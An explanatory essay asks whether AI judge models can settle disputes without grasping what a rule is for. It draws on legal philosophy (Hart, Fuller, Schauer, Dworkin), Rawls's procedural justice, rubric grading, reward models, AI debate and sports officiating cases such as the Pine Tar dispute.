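# Can an AI judge settle a dispute without understanding what the dispute is for?

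## What would it mean for a judge to understand a dispute?

A judge model is a language model that gives a verdict on an answer, an argument or a case. Developers use judge models to grade other models' work, to supply the reward when training new models, and to pick a winner when two models argue against each other. People have also begun to use them on legal and commercial claims. Most judge models work from written instructions, roughly as a court works from statutes. These instructions only approximately express what their writer wanted, so it matters whether the judge has to know what that was or whether clear instructions and a fair procedure are enough.

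### The dog and the parrot

A restaurant owner puts up a "No dogs" sign because noisy pets have been disturbing the customers. Four people then come in. The first has a barking dog, the second is blind and has a quiet guide dog, the third has a squawking parrot, and the fourth has brought a friend but no animal. Which of them has broken the rule?

Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, put cases very like these to people and to language models, to see whether they go by a rule's text or by its purpose. The wording of a rule is what its text says, read apart from the reason for it. The purpose is what the rule's maker wanted it to achieve. Together they give four cells:

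| | By the purpose, keep out | By the purpose, let in |
|---|---|---|
| **By the wording, keep out** | Barking dog | Guide dog (divergent) |
| **By the wording, let in** | Squawking parrot (divergent) | Guest with no animal |

A judge who knew only the sign and a judge who knew only the owner's reason would reach the same verdicts on the barking dog and the guest with no animal. The guide dog and the parrot are divergent cases, in which the wording and the purpose lead to different verdicts. Only divergent cases can show whether a judge is following the wording or the purpose, however many barking-dog cases the judge decides correctly.

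The guide dog and the parrot differ in one way, though. Schauer (1991), a legal philosopher, used the same sign in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, contrasting a seeing-eye dog with bears and pigs. Letting the guide dog in narrows the rule, while throwing the pig out widens it, and an official who widens a rule seems to claim more power than one who declines to apply it. Schauer warned that this depends on which official mistakes you think are worse. It also depends on how you interpret what the sign leaves out. If the owner wrote "dogs" but could have written "pets", perhaps the rule wasn't meant to cover parrots.

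A judge who looks to a rule's purpose needs a limit on which purposes count, because each purpose serves a broader one. The sign is there to keep the room quiet, a quiet room keeps customers contented, and contented customers presumably help pay the rent. Schauer distinguishes a decision-maker who looks to the reason behind a particular rule from one who weighs every consideration. A judge who admits the guide dog because it is quiet is reading the rule in light of its purpose, but one who admits the barking dog because its owner spends a lot on wine has stopped applying the rule.

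### Four things a judge can understand

"Understanding the dispute" can mean understanding its wording, its subject, its purpose, or how somebody will use the verdict. A judge can understand any one of these without understanding the next.

A judge can understand the wording of a dispute without understanding its subject. In *Parke-Davis & Co. v. H.K. Mulford Co* (Hand, 1911), Learned Hand, then a US district judge, had to decide whether a gland extract called Adrin infringed the patents on Adrenalin. A good part of his opinion is close reading. One patent claim covered a substance free from "inert and associated gland-tissue", another a substance free from "inert constituents". Adrin contained a good deal of an inorganic salt. Hand held that the salt was not gland-tissue but was an inert constituent, so Adrin fell under the first claim but not the second. Later in the opinion, he complained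 that the law let a man decide such questions "without any knowledge of even the rudiments of chemistry" (reproduced in Halle, *Avoiding Those Wearing Propeller Hats*).

Hand was being a little hard on himself, since he discusses atoms and molecules sensibly in the opinion. But where the laboratory results conflicted, he admitted that he couldn't explain one of them, and he fell back partly on a legal presumption in the patent's favor. He lacked subject knowledge, which is the ability to work out the right answer to the disputed question oneself. The board game Go is a clearer example. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) points out that a novice can count the score of a finished game and see who won, and still have no idea whether any particular move was good.

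The Adrenalin case also shows that someone can know the subject of a dispute without knowing its purpose. The extract had to be "practically free" of organic contamination, and the chemists had tests that could detect a mere trace. Those tests could measure the contamination, but whether the amount was small enough to meet the "practically free" standard depended on what the purity was for. Hand looked at what happened when doctors injected the drug. The only trouble on record came from solutions that were too strong, and even those showed no sign of contamination.

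Jurors in a criminal trial know its purpose, which is to convict the defendant if, and only if, he committed the offense, but they are not supposed to consider how their verdict will be used. The Ninth Circuit's *6.22 Jury Consideration of Punishment*, a model instruction for US federal trials, forbids them to consider the punishment when they decide on guilt. In *Shannon v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court explained that the jury finds the facts and the judge sentences, and that information about sentencing would distract and confuse jurors. The Court therefore did not require trial judges to tell jurors what follows a verdict of not guilty by reason of insanity.

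Even this rule has an exception. The Ninth Circuit cites a 2025 decision, *United States v. Dencklau*, which upheld an instruction telling jurors that some cooperating witnesses faced the death penalty. That is a fact about punishment, but it also bears on whether a witness has a reason to lie. Courts withhold some facts from jurors on purpose, and decide with some care which ones, so a judge who understands more does not always judge better. A judge model may well lack such information by accident. It can give an answer seven out of ten with nothing in its instructions to show whether the score will be used to rank models or to train another one.

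Nunes and colleagues treat competence as a pattern in behavior, so none of this requires a theory of what goes on inside a language model. Responses should stay the same when irrelevant details change and shift when relevant ones do. In the restaurant example, if the sign stays the same but the owner's reason changes from noise to customers who are allergic to dog hair, the guide dog becomes a problem and the parrot no longer is (leaving aside disability law, which in many places would settle the guide dog's case anyway). A judge who goes by the sign's purpose should then reverse both verdicts, while one who goes by its wording has no reason to change either.

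### When is a correct procedure enough?

A judge who misses what a dispute is for might still reach the right verdict if the procedure is good enough. In *A Theory of Justice*, the philosopher John Rawls (1999) sorted procedures by what they can guarantee, and his three examples are still the easiest introduction to the idea.

Some people want to divide a cake equally, so one of them cuts it and takes the last piece. He will cut equal slices, because any other cut leaves him with the smallest. Rawls calls this perfect procedural justice, because there is a standard for the right result that does not depend on the procedure, and a procedure that is sure to meet it. The cutter needs only self-interest and a steady hand, not a sense of fairness, because whoever designed the procedure supplied all the understanding. As Rawls says, the design assumes, among other things, that the cutter wants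 as large a piece as he can get. If he dislikes cake, the procedure no longer guarantees equal slices, and it takes a person who knows what the cutting is for to notice.

A criminal trial also has an independent standard, since the defendant either committed the offense or didn't. But no set of rules always leads to the correct verdict. An innocent man can go to prison even when everyone in the courtroom follows the law carefully. Rawls called this imperfect procedural justice, and he thought the perfect kind was rare, if not impossible, in cases of much practical interest.

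Gambling is an example of pure procedural justice, which has no separate standard for checking the outcome. If several people voluntarily make a series of fair bets, with no cheating and no bet favoring either side on average, the final distribution of money is fair, or at least not unfair, whatever it is. But somebody must actually carry out the procedure. You can't hand all the money to one player on the grounds that she might have won it.

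Following the procedure makes the result right only in pure procedural justice. The cake-cutting procedure reliably produces a right result, but equal slices would be just as equal if someone had cut them by luck. So we should first ask of any dispute whether a right answer exists apart from the procedure. If not, the judge only has to check that everyone followed the rules. If so, someone has to know what would count as right, and the hard question is whether it must be the judge.

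### Where judge models work

Most of what judge models do resembles the trial, and grading is the most straightforward example. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training language models, reprints a well-known prompt for grading. The judge model receives a user's question and two answers, and must weigh the answers' helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail while disregarding their order and length. It then briefly explains its assessment and names a winner or a tie. Nothing in the prompt indicates who wants to know or why.

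Often the judge model grades by a rubric, a written list of criteria. In the notation of Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, a rubric for a prompt x consists of criteria c₁ to c_K. The judge model gives the answer y a score s on each criterion, and the total is a weighted sum, with weights w₁ to w_K that fix how much each criterion counts:

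r(x, y) = w₁·s(c₁, x, y) + … + w_K·s(c_K, x, y)

In one of Lambert's examples, a museum curator asks for five obscure artifacts for an exhibit on the mysteries of the ancient world. The rubric has ten criteria, such as naming exactly five artifacts, choosing them from different cultures and periods, and writing engaging prose, but none mentions obscurity. An answer listing five world-famous artifacts, each with a good mystery attached, could get full marks and still be useless to the curator.

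A few grading tasks are closer to the cake example. A proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, isn't affected by fatigue or charm. But Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) note in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that when a system translates ordinary mathematics into formal statements for such a program, the formal theorem may not match the claim somebody wanted to prove. The program can confirm that the theorem as written has been proved, but a person still has to check that it states the intended claim.

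In training, a judge's verdicts change the model being judged. A reward model scores another model's outputs during training, and the other model learns to produce whatever scores well. Lambert explains that the standard way to build a reward model is to take a language model, make it output a single number, and fit it to pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. If two answers get the scores r₁ and r₂, the reward model's estimate of the chance that people prefer the first is 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). Equal scores mean 50%, and a lead of two points means about 88%. The training pairs record which answer won but not why, so any grasp of purpose the reward model has must come from the pattern of winners.

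Reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF, trains a model on the verdicts of a judge model instead of human ones. The name comes from Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, in which the judge model receives two answers and some written principles and picks the answer that fits them better. Anthropic calls the list of principles a constitution. Shan and Shao distinguish a constitution, which applies to every prompt, from a rubric in the narrow sense, which applies to a single prompt. Much of RLAIF's appeal is that it costs less than human feedback. Lambert puts a single human comparison at around a dollar or more, and one from a model at less than a cent.

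Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a protocol for cases in which the judge knows less than the models it judges. Two models each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge then names a winner, and one model's gain is the other's loss. The sample instruction to the judge is to pick the agent who "said the most useful true thing". In one of their examples, the question is where to go on vacation. One model proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debaters can supply all the facts about passports, but to decide which statement is most useful, the judge still has to be able to rank one vacation above another, and that depends on what the traveler wants from a vacation.

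Experiments usually narrow the judge's task. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), each debater must defend one of two opposing answers, and the judge reads the transcript and tries to choose the correct one. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge asks it questions. Zhang and colleagues observe that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in consultancy. Debate, too, is imperfect in Rawls's sense. It rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

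Legal and commercial disputes are more mixed. Nunes and colleagues note that language models are increasingly used in legal practice, and one could plausibly decide a claim over a refund or a late delivery. Two firms may agree to accept whatever an arbitrator decides just to end the quarrel, and for them the outcome is rather like that of a fair bet. If they want the arbitrator to find out who broke the contract, they are asking for something like a trial. And if the contract's wording and purpose diverge, finding the facts won't be enough. The blind guest and a waiter pointing at the sign can agree on everything that happened at lunch and still disagree about what would make a verdict correct.

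## Why do some legal theorists want judges to ignore a rule's purpose?

Formalism is the view that a judge should apply the wording of a rule and set aside its purpose and consequences. Several careful legal theorists have defended at least part of this view. Purposivism is the opposing view, that a judge should read a rule in light of its purpose. The two sides still argue over examples from a 1958 exchange in the *Harvard Law Review* between an Oxford philosopher and a Harvard law professor.

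### Vehicles in the park

In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, Hart (1958) imagined a rule that forbids people to take a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly forbids cars, but it is less clear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or airplanes. Hart thought that a general word must have some standard cases that nobody doubts, or we couldn't use it to communicate. He called these the core of its meaning. He called the debatable cases, which resemble the standard ones in some ways but not in others, the "penumbra". The wording doesn't settle whether a toy car counts as a vehicle under the rule, so somebody has to decide. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (Caputo, 2024) explains that these decisions become precedents over time, which help with later unclear cases.

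Hart wanted judges to think about social aims in the penumbra, though he can look like the formalist of the pair. He criticized the judge who doesn't notice that he has a choice. Such a judge thinks of an ordinary car, picks out a few features (it runs on land, carries a person and moves under its own power) and makes them the test for what counts as a vehicle in every rule. He then bans an electric toy car and lets in bicycles. People call this an excess of logic, but Hart replied that judges can use logic to work out what follows only after they have decided, on other grounds, how to classify the toy car.

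He also did not think that attending to purpose makes a judge good. A judge can understand what a rule is for without approving of it, and a Nazi court that worked out which sentence would best frighten the public was deciding intelligently with an aim in mind.

Hart disagreed with the purposivists about how judges should decide clear cases. Some purposivists wanted to count a rule's aims as part of the rule, so that a judge would consult them in every case. Hart thought this was unnecessary, since we can say that laws are incomplete and that judges must fill the gaps sensibly. He also wrote that "even if there are borderlines, there must first be lines." If judges consulted a rule's aims in every case, he thought, every case would be open to reconsideration on grounds of policy, and rules would not control courts at all.

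### The truck and the sleeping passenger

Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, answered that even the easy cases depend on purpose. We know that a noisy car must stay out of the park because we can see roughly what the rule against vehicles is for. The town may have wanted quiet or may have wanted to protect people out walking, but either aim would keep the car out, so we never stop to ask which. Fuller then imagined that some local patriots want to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. Their neighbors think it an eyesore and cite the rule. Fuller asked whether the truck belongs to the core or to the penumbra.

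Fuller's other example is a law that fines people five dollars for sleeping in a railway station. The police arrest two men. One is a passenger who was waiting for a delayed train at three in the morning, sitting upright and gently snoring. The other had brought a blanket and pillow and settled down for the night, but had not yet fallen asleep. Fuller asks whether a judge who frees the passenger and fines the man with the pillow has been unfaithful to the law.

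Schauer (2008) argues in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* that the station example is a better test than the truck. One could say that a truck bolted to a pedestal is no longer a vehicle, which would remove the conflict between the rule's wording and its purpose. Sleep is a physiological state, so it is harder to deny that the passenger was sleeping. The two arrests also show both ways that wording and purpose can diverge. The passenger, like the guide dog, falls under the rule's wording but not its purpose, so freeing the passenger only narrows the law. The man with the pillow is like the parrot, and fining him extends the law to something it doesn't mention.

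In *Formalism* (1988), Schauer distinguishes several things Fuller might have meant by these cases. He might have meant that a legal system needs some escape from absurd results, or that courts should always read a rule by its purpose. Both are claims about what courts should do, and both assume that the words already mean something, since otherwise there would be nothing to escape from. Fuller might also have meant that words have no meaning until we know the speaker's purpose. Schauer thinks this is false. He can understand most of an Australian newspaper from 1827, though he would understand more if he knew the history. Similarly, the truck raises a question under the rule against vehicles only because it is a vehicle. If the patriots had wanted to plant a bed of poppies instead, nobody would have cited the rule.

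Hart can therefore answer that the wording still settles the cases Fuller found, even though the verdict is bad. He later moved closer to Fuller's view. In *The Concept of Law* he held that legal rules are always open to exceptions that nobody can list in advance, and in 1983 he accepted that a legal system might fix a rule's core by its purpose instead of its language, so by then he could have accepted an exception for the truck. On Schauer's reading, they still disagreed about whether reading rules by their purpose is part of what law is, as Fuller believed, or a practice that a legal system may adopt or refuse.

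### Rules that cover too much and too little

The fullest explanation of why a legal system might ignore a rule's purpose is in Schauer's book *Playing by the Rules*, which he summarizes in the article with the "No dogs" sign. He treats a rule as a generalization that serves some purpose. A minimum driving age of sixteen, for example, is meant to keep irresponsible drivers off the road, but it excludes some fifteen-year-olds who would drive responsibly and allows many adults who don't. According to DeCew, who reviewed the book, Schauer does not consider such rules defective. Any generalization will give the wrong result in some cases, and even one that seems to fit its purpose perfectly may fail in a case that nobody imagined.

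Sometimes applying a rule would not serve its purpose. If a judge treats the rule as a rule of thumb and drops it in every such case, the rule adds nothing, since she would reach the same verdicts if she knew only the purpose. Schauer calls a generalization "entrenched" when judges follow it even in these cases, and he thinks it is a real rule only to the extent that they do.

Ignoring a rule's purpose can lead to results that are hard to defend. In *United States v. Locke* (1985), a statute required people to file certain papers before December 31. Congress had almost certainly meant to include the last day of the year. The plaintiffs filed on December 31, and the Supreme Court held that they were too late.

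Lawmakers can avoid such results by writing a standard instead. A rule, in the narrow sense, makes the verdict depend on stated facts, such as a speed above fifty-five miles an hour. A standard requires an evaluation, so a police officer instructed to "ensure safe driving" has to work out what is safe. A Montana law required drivers only to be "reasonable" and "prudent" until the state's supreme court struck it down in 1998. Nobody can apply a standard like that while ignoring its purpose, because the words alone settle too little, so formalism is advice about rules. A typical rubric mixes rules such as "name exactly five artifacts" with standards such as "write engaging prose", so a judge model could not be a formalist about the whole list even if its developer wanted it to be.

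### Why tie a judge's hands?

Schauer concedes that rules don't produce the best verdicts, because a judge who may consider everything can reach the best verdict in each case, while one who must follow a rule can at most match her. In *Formalism*, he asks what is so good about deciding by rules and first answers "nothing", but he then identifies several benefits.

One reason is predictability. Schauer imagines a family that drives up to the park in a pickup truck, sees the sign banning vehicles and turns around without a judge having to be involved. If the park keeper could admit any vehicle that didn't undermine the rule's purpose, the family would have to guess what he thought the purpose was. An electric car would be acceptable if the town wanted quiet or clean air, but much less so if it wanted to prevent accidents. Precise wording doesn't guarantee predictability, however. Schauer invents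 a sign that bans vehicles according to the sum of two perimeter measurements, which the reader must compare with an average for large American cars. This rule is easy to misapply even though it gives the keeper no discretion.

Equal treatment gives only limited support for ignoring a rule's purpose. A keeper who follows the wording gives every driver the same answer, however charming or well connected, which protects against favoritism. But this treats people equally only by the rule's own categories. The dozing passenger and a man who spends every night in the station would pay the same five dollars, although the purpose of the law is a good reason to treat them differently. Schauer sees nothing essentially just in a system of rules. He gives more weight to stability, because judges who cannot change existing rules for the better are also prevented from making them worse.

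The argument about power doesn't depend on the judge's ability. The US Constitution lets people become senators at thirty. If Congress raised the minimum age to thirty-five because it was now a better sign of maturity, most Americans would say Congress had no right to do so, even if it was correct about maturity. Schauer also thinks one can plausibly hold that the public should decide the moral questions of national government, even if the philosophers at the University of Michigan would answer them better. Someone who limits a judge's power for this reason would still limit it if the judge understood purposes very well.

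A decision-maker's ability matters again when the worry is that she will make mistakes. Schauer imagines a police officer who wants to tap a suspect's phone without the legally required court order. She is convinced that the man is dangerous and that no abuse will follow, and she may be right. But the people who write the rule have to consider every officer who will feel equally convinced, including those who are wrong. It can therefore be rational for the officer to do what she thinks best, and just as rational for the people who design her job to stop her. Schauer calls this the asymmetry of authority.

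One way to discourage officers from breaking a rule would be to punish every breach, but few people are willing to punish an officer whose breach turned out well. Schauer suggests punishing only the breaches that turn out badly, but very severely. A sensible officer would then break the rule only when she was nearly certain it would turn out well.

### Counting the mistakes

A procedure that makes six mistakes in a thousand cases is better than one that makes ten, Schauer argues, even if some of the six are glaring. He gives no formula, but the comparison is easy to write down. Let d be the share of divergent cases. Let e₁ be a purposive judge's error rate in those cases and e₀ her error rate in all the others. Then, measured by the rule's purpose:

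Error rate of a perfect reader of the wording = d

Error rate of the purposive judge = d·e₁ + (1 − d)·e₀

A judge who follows only a rule's wording gets a case wrong whenever the wording and the purpose conflict, and gets every other case right. A judge who follows the purpose decides most of those conflicts correctly, but she can also make mistakes in cases where the wording would have given the right answer. Under a rule against dogs, for example, she might admit a barking dog because its owner swears that it is usually quiet.

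Suppose that 5% of cases are divergent, and that the purposive judge errs in 20% of those and in 5% of the rest. Her total is 1% plus 4.75%, or 5.75%, against 5% for the reader of the wording. She does far better in the divergent cases and still loses, because there are nineteen ordinary cases for each divergent one. If she errs in only 2% of the ordinary cases, her total falls to 2.9% and she wins easily. The two judges tie when

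e₀ = d·(1 − e₁)/(1 − d)

which in this example is about 4.2%. So the choice between them can depend less on how well a judge handles the strange cases than on how often she talks herself out of the right answer in the plain ones.

These figures are only an illustration, and they rest on some generous assumptions. Each case has two possible verdicts, one of which is right given the rule's purpose. The error rates stay fixed, all mistakes are equally bad, and the judge who follows the wording never misreads it. If he misreads it in 1% of cases, whether or not wording and purpose diverge, his error rate rises to 5.9% and he does worse than even the weaker purposive judge. Schauer would count the harm mistakes do as well as their frequency, and the judge who follows the wording also does worse than her if a mistake in a divergent case does, on average, about a fifth more harm than a mistake elsewhere.

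The calculation also measures error only against the rule's purpose. It ignores predictability and limits on power, so a formalist who cares about them could reasonably accept the higher error rate. Someone who thinks judges must obey the text would not agree that a judge who follows the wording makes mistakes in cases where the wording and the purpose lead to different results.

### The grandson's inheritance

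In *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), New York's highest court had to decide whether Elmer Palmer could inherit under the will of the grandfather he had killed. The state's statute on wills made no exception for murderers, and judges on both sides agreed that, read literally, it gave Palmer the property. The majority refused to let him have it, on the principle that nobody should profit from his own wrong.

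The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made the case famous. He argued that hard cases need principles as well as rules, and that these principles are already part of the law, so a judge who looks only at the statute overlooks some of the law she is supposed to apply. Dworkin's approach goes further than reading a statute by its own purpose, because the principle about wrongdoers comes from outside the statute on wills. Schauer suspects that Hart would have objected to it for that reason, even after Hart accepted that purpose has a role in interpreting rules.

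Schauer points out that Dworkin's example, *Riggs*, was for a long time the minority view. Many American courts knew the principle and still allowed unworthy heirs to inherit, including some who had caused the death. He concludes that American judges treat a rule as a strong presumption, which they follow unless they have a very good reason not to.

*Formalism* shows how this would work at the park gate. The judge keeps out ordinary cars, as both the wording and the purpose require. She also keeps out a silent electric golf cart that can't exceed ten miles an hour, because excluding it is a bit silly but tolerable. She lets in the memorial truck, because excluding it would be preposterous. Suppose that one in five of the cases where wording and purpose conflict is as glaring as the truck, and that she gets all of those right and otherwise sticks to the wording. She would then err in 4% of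 cases in the earlier example, fewer than the pure formalist or the weaker purposive judge, but more than the purposive judge who makes few mistakes in ordinary cases.

Schauer thinks a judge can briefly consider a rule's purpose without deciding the whole case afresh, but he admits that this is an instinct about an empirical question. His compromise also gives up the idea of a judge who knows only the text, because she has to recognize when a verdict is absurd given the rule's purpose, even if she doesn't have to weigh purposes finely.

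### Do judges follow rules anyway?

The legal realists, a loose group of American writers who were most active in the 1930s, doubted that rules decide cases. In the strong version of their view, a judge works out which result would be just or sensible and then finds a rule to justify it. One of them, Karl Llewellyn, wrote in 1930 that rules matter because they help you predict what judges will do, and are otherwise "pretty playthings". If that is right, telling judges to follow the wording is pointless, and the perfect reader assumed in the calculation doesn't exist.

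Hart notes that Llewellyn himself later called these "unhappy words". Schauer accepts that some judges decide first and look for rules afterwards. How many do so is a matter for research, and the rudimentary studies available in 1988 suggested that rules constrain judges only some of the time. Judges also often enforce a rule while complaining about the result, and they would presumably have decided differently if they had felt free to do justice.

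The realists' best evidence came from appeals, which are an unrepresentative sample because people rarely pay lawyers to fight a case that the wording clearly settles against them. Llewellyn knew this, and said litigated disputes were as unrepresentative of normal life as homicidal mania or sleeping sickness. The share of divergent cases, d, therefore depends on where the judge sits. A park keeper mostly deals with ordinary cars, but an appeal court gets cases like the truck on its pedestal. If 30% of the cases that reach a court are divergent, a judge who applies the wording perfectly errs in 30% of them. The purposive judge, who errs in 20% of divergent cases and 5% of the rest, did worse than the formalist at the park gate but now errs in only 9.5% of cases. It can therefore be better to apply a rule by its wording at the gate and by its purpose on appeal.

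In *Formalism*, Schauer imagines a legal system run like a sporting event, with officials who patrol the streets and throw a flag at every tort, crime or breach of etiquette. Most of the cases they saw would be clear, so they would rarely need to think about a rule's purpose. Umpires already work this way, and so does a judge model that grades every answer another system produces, at least while nobody is searching for answers that satisfy the rubric but defeat its purpose.

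## What do umpires and their machines show?

At his Senate confirmation hearing in 2005, John Roberts, now Chief Justice of the United States, compared judges to baseball umpires. "Umpires don't make the rules; they apply them," he said. Many lawyers objected that judging is harder than that. Blake, who had umpired youth baseball, argued in *Umpires as Legal Realists* (2012) that Roberts had described umpiring wrongly too.

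Roberts was talking about calling balls and strikes. A pitch that the batter lets go by is a strike if any part of the ball passes through the strike zone, and a ball otherwise. Three strikes put the batter out, and four balls let him walk to first base. The rulebook defines the zone as the space over home plate between the hollow below the batter's kneecap and a line halfway between his shoulders and the top of his pants.

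Good umpires consider how and why people are playing when they call strikes, according to *Law and Sports Officiating* by Graber, a political scientist who had officiated more than a thousand amateur games. If the job were plain geometry, he argues, an umpire could do it professionally without knowing how or why people play baseball. He would need excellent eyesight, the memorized definition of the strike zone and the nerve not to flinch. Adults who play softball for fun mostly want to swing the bat, so umpires call strikes on pitches outside the zone. In children's games, umpires widen the zone when strict calls would produce so many walks that nobody would have fun or learn anything. Even in the major leagues, Blake notes, umpires almost never called a strike above the belt, although the written zone goes higher.

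Roberts therefore misdescribed what umpires do, though he might still be right about how they should rule. Baseball's most famous rules dispute was about that question.

### Too much pine tar

On July 24, 1983, the New York Yankees led the Kansas City Royals 4–3 in the ninth inning, and the Royals were one out from losing. George Brett then hit a two-run home run to put the Royals ahead 5–4. The Yankees' manager, Billy Martin, asked the umpires to measure Brett's bat. Players put pine tar, a sticky substance, on the handle to improve their grip, but the rules allowed it only on the bottom eighteen inches of the bat. Martin had known about Brett's bat since the spring and had waited for a good moment to object. The umpires measured the bat against home plate, which is seventeen inches wide, and found that the tar went too far. They called Brett out, which gave the Yankees a 4–3 win.

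Belliotti (2012), in *Billy Martin and Jurisprudence*, reconstructs the umpires' reasoning from three rules. The first set the eighteen-inch limit. The second defined an "illegally batted ball" to include one hit with a bat that broke the first rule. Under the third, a batter who hit such a ball was out. One of the umpires, Nick Bremigan, later wrote that the crew had no choice, but that no umpire would think the result fair, just or honest. So the crew could see that the verdict was bad but believed the wording required it.

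The Royals protested to Lee MacPhail, the president of the American League, who made the final decision on whether umpires had misapplied a rule (though not on whether a pitch was a strike). MacPhail consulted members of the rules committee and concluded that the limit was mainly meant to stop tar from spoiling balls, which clubs then had to replace. That is a good reason to take the bat away, but not to cancel a home run, unless the tar also made the ball go farther. The Yankees' owner, George Steinbrenner, complained that MacPhail was no scientist and couldn't judge that. In the terms used earlier, he was accusing MacPhail of lacking subject knowledge. But league regulations already stated that pine tar in itself did not count as doctoring a bat, so MacPhail didn't have to work out the physics. He restored the home run. The teams played the last few outs on August 18, and the Royals won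 5–4.

The umpires had a reasonable case. A player who doctored his bat to hit the ball farther was out, was ejected, and might be punished further. The league's regulation on pine tar barred ejection and suspension but did not mention the out, so a careful reader could conclude that the out still applied. In 1975, umpires had called two other players, Thurman Munson and Steve Stone, out for too much pine tar, and neither team officially protested. MacPhail himself called the 1983 crew's reading "technically defensible" and blamed the rulebook.

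Belliotti thinks the umpires were wrong even about the wording. The rule that set the limit also named removal of the bat as the penalty. MacPhail had rejected a similar protest in 1975, over two home runs by John Mayberry, and the league had then told umpires that the penalties for doctored bats did not apply to pine tar. On this view, the umpires overlooked part of the written rules, so they were not following the letter of the law against its spirit. Tallarita's *Calling Balls and Strikes* reports that the legal philosopher Mitchell Berman disagrees. Berman thinks the text favored the umpires but that other principles of baseball outweighed it, including what the rulemakers intended and the idea that athletic excellence should decide games.

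If Belliotti is right, a thorough reader of the rule's wording would have reached the same verdict as MacPhail, so the Pine Tar Case is not a clear example of wording and purpose leading to different verdicts. It is better evidence about who could find out the rule's purpose. MacPhail had several days and could telephone the people who wrote the rule, while the umpires had to decide on the field after a brief conference.

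### Are rules all an umpire has to work with?

The crew chief, Joe Brinkman, defended the call by saying that "Rules are all an umpire has to work with," according to Pitcher List's *Can We Ignore the Written Rules of Baseball*. J. S. Russell, a philosopher of sport, turned the remark into a question for the title of a 1999 article and answered no. He argued, in a passage Tallarita quotes, that umpires can also draw on a "coherent and principled account of the point and purposes that underlie the game".

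Umpires need some understanding of what the rules are for when a case isn't covered by them. An earthquake interrupted the 1989 World Series for ten days. Blake recounts that before play resumed, the umpires told both managers that if a tremor struck while the ball was in play, the ball would stay live, as if it had taken a bad hop. The rulebook doesn't mention earthquakes, but it lets umpires rule on points it doesn't cover. Their ruling extended the way baseball already treats bad luck, so it wasn't arbitrary.

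Berman argued in *On Interpretivism and Formalism in Sports Officiating* (2011) that an umpire can accept Russell's view without reading the written rules loosely. Interpretivism here is the view that a sport's norms include the principles that make the best sense of its rules, and those principles may themselves favor sticking to the text. This may be true of baseball, which Belliotti says is meant to make every ruling easy and to keep umpires from theorizing. If so, the right instruction to a major-league umpire might be to apply the wording and stop thinking about the point of the game. But someone who understands that point still has to decide that this is the right instruction, and might well give a different one to an umpire of ten-year-olds.

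### Should referees go easy at the end?

Berman (2011) also argued, in *Let 'em Play*, that basketball referees may be right to ignore minor contact in the last moments of a close game, as fans expect, even though this looks inconsistent. He summarized the argument in posts under the same title on a law blog, The Volokh Conspiracy.

A penalty has to hurt the offender more than the foul helped, or it wouldn't deter anybody. Late in a close game, every event has a bigger effect on who wins. Suppose that early on a foul raises a team's chance of winning by half a percentage point and the penalty lowers it by one point. In the last minute the same foul might be worth five points and the same penalty ten. The penalty is still twice as large as the benefit of the foul, but the gap between them has grown from half a point to five. Berman adds that a contest goes better when the result reflects the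 skills the sport is mainly designed to test. If avoiding light contact is only a minor skill in basketball, a referee has some reason not to let it decide the game.

To apply this, a referee has to know the score, the time left and which skills matter most in basketball, as well as the purpose of the rule against contact. Berman appeals to the purpose of the whole sport, which lies behind the purpose of that rule, much as paying the rent lay behind the purpose of a restaurant's "No dogs" sign.

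Berman became interested in the subject through tennis. A line judge had called a foot fault on Serena Williams at a tense stage of a match, for touching the baseline as she served, and the former champion John McEnroe thought she deserved some leniency. The basketball argument doesn't cover this case. As Berman explains in another post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a foul is a forbidden act with a penalty attached, so one can ask whether the penalty is too large. A foot fault is more like a will with too few witnesses. The serve is invalid, just as a pitch outside the zone isn't a strike, and there is no separate penalty to compare with the offense.

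He therefore needed a different argument, which he gives in another post on The Volokh Conspiracy. Tennis requires the ball to land inside a marked box because hitting a precise target is the skill being tested. Berman calls this a "true rule". The baseline may be different, because players may only be meant to serve from roughly there, with a sharp line drawn so that officials don't have to argue about "roughly" on every serve. That would make it a "rulified standard", a standard written as a rule for convenience. Officials should normally enforce it as written. They may apply the underlying standard instead only when enforcing the rule would be unusually harmful and an exception would do little damage to predictability.

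Berman thought a late foot fault probably met both conditions. One reason was that tennis did not then use Hawk-Eye, its electronic tracking system, to judge foot faults, so few people would notice the exception. This is the least comfortable part of the argument, because it makes an official's discretion depend on players and spectators being unable to see that she is using it.

Sidhu (2011), in *Temporal Variance, Hockey, and the Wartime Constitution*, answered Berman with evidence from ice hockey. One count from the 2008 National Hockey League playoffs found that referees called 273 minor penalties in first periods, 275 in second periods and 185 in third periods. Players may have caused some of that drop by being more careful late in games. But a separate count found that two pairs of referees called only 15% and 16% of their penalties in the third period, while three other pairs called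 between 31% and 35%, close to an even share. A player couldn't know how strictly the rules would apply without knowing who was refereeing.

Sidhu also argued that leniency helps whichever team is breaking the rules, and so makes the referee look partial. In hockey, leniency may favor a style of play, because hard physical contact is one of the skills the sport rewards. Berman had limited his argument to sports where contact is a side issue, so he could accept that it works less well in hockey. Much still depends on the official's theory of the sport, because a referee who is wrong about what hockey is for will tilt the result while believing that she is protecting it.

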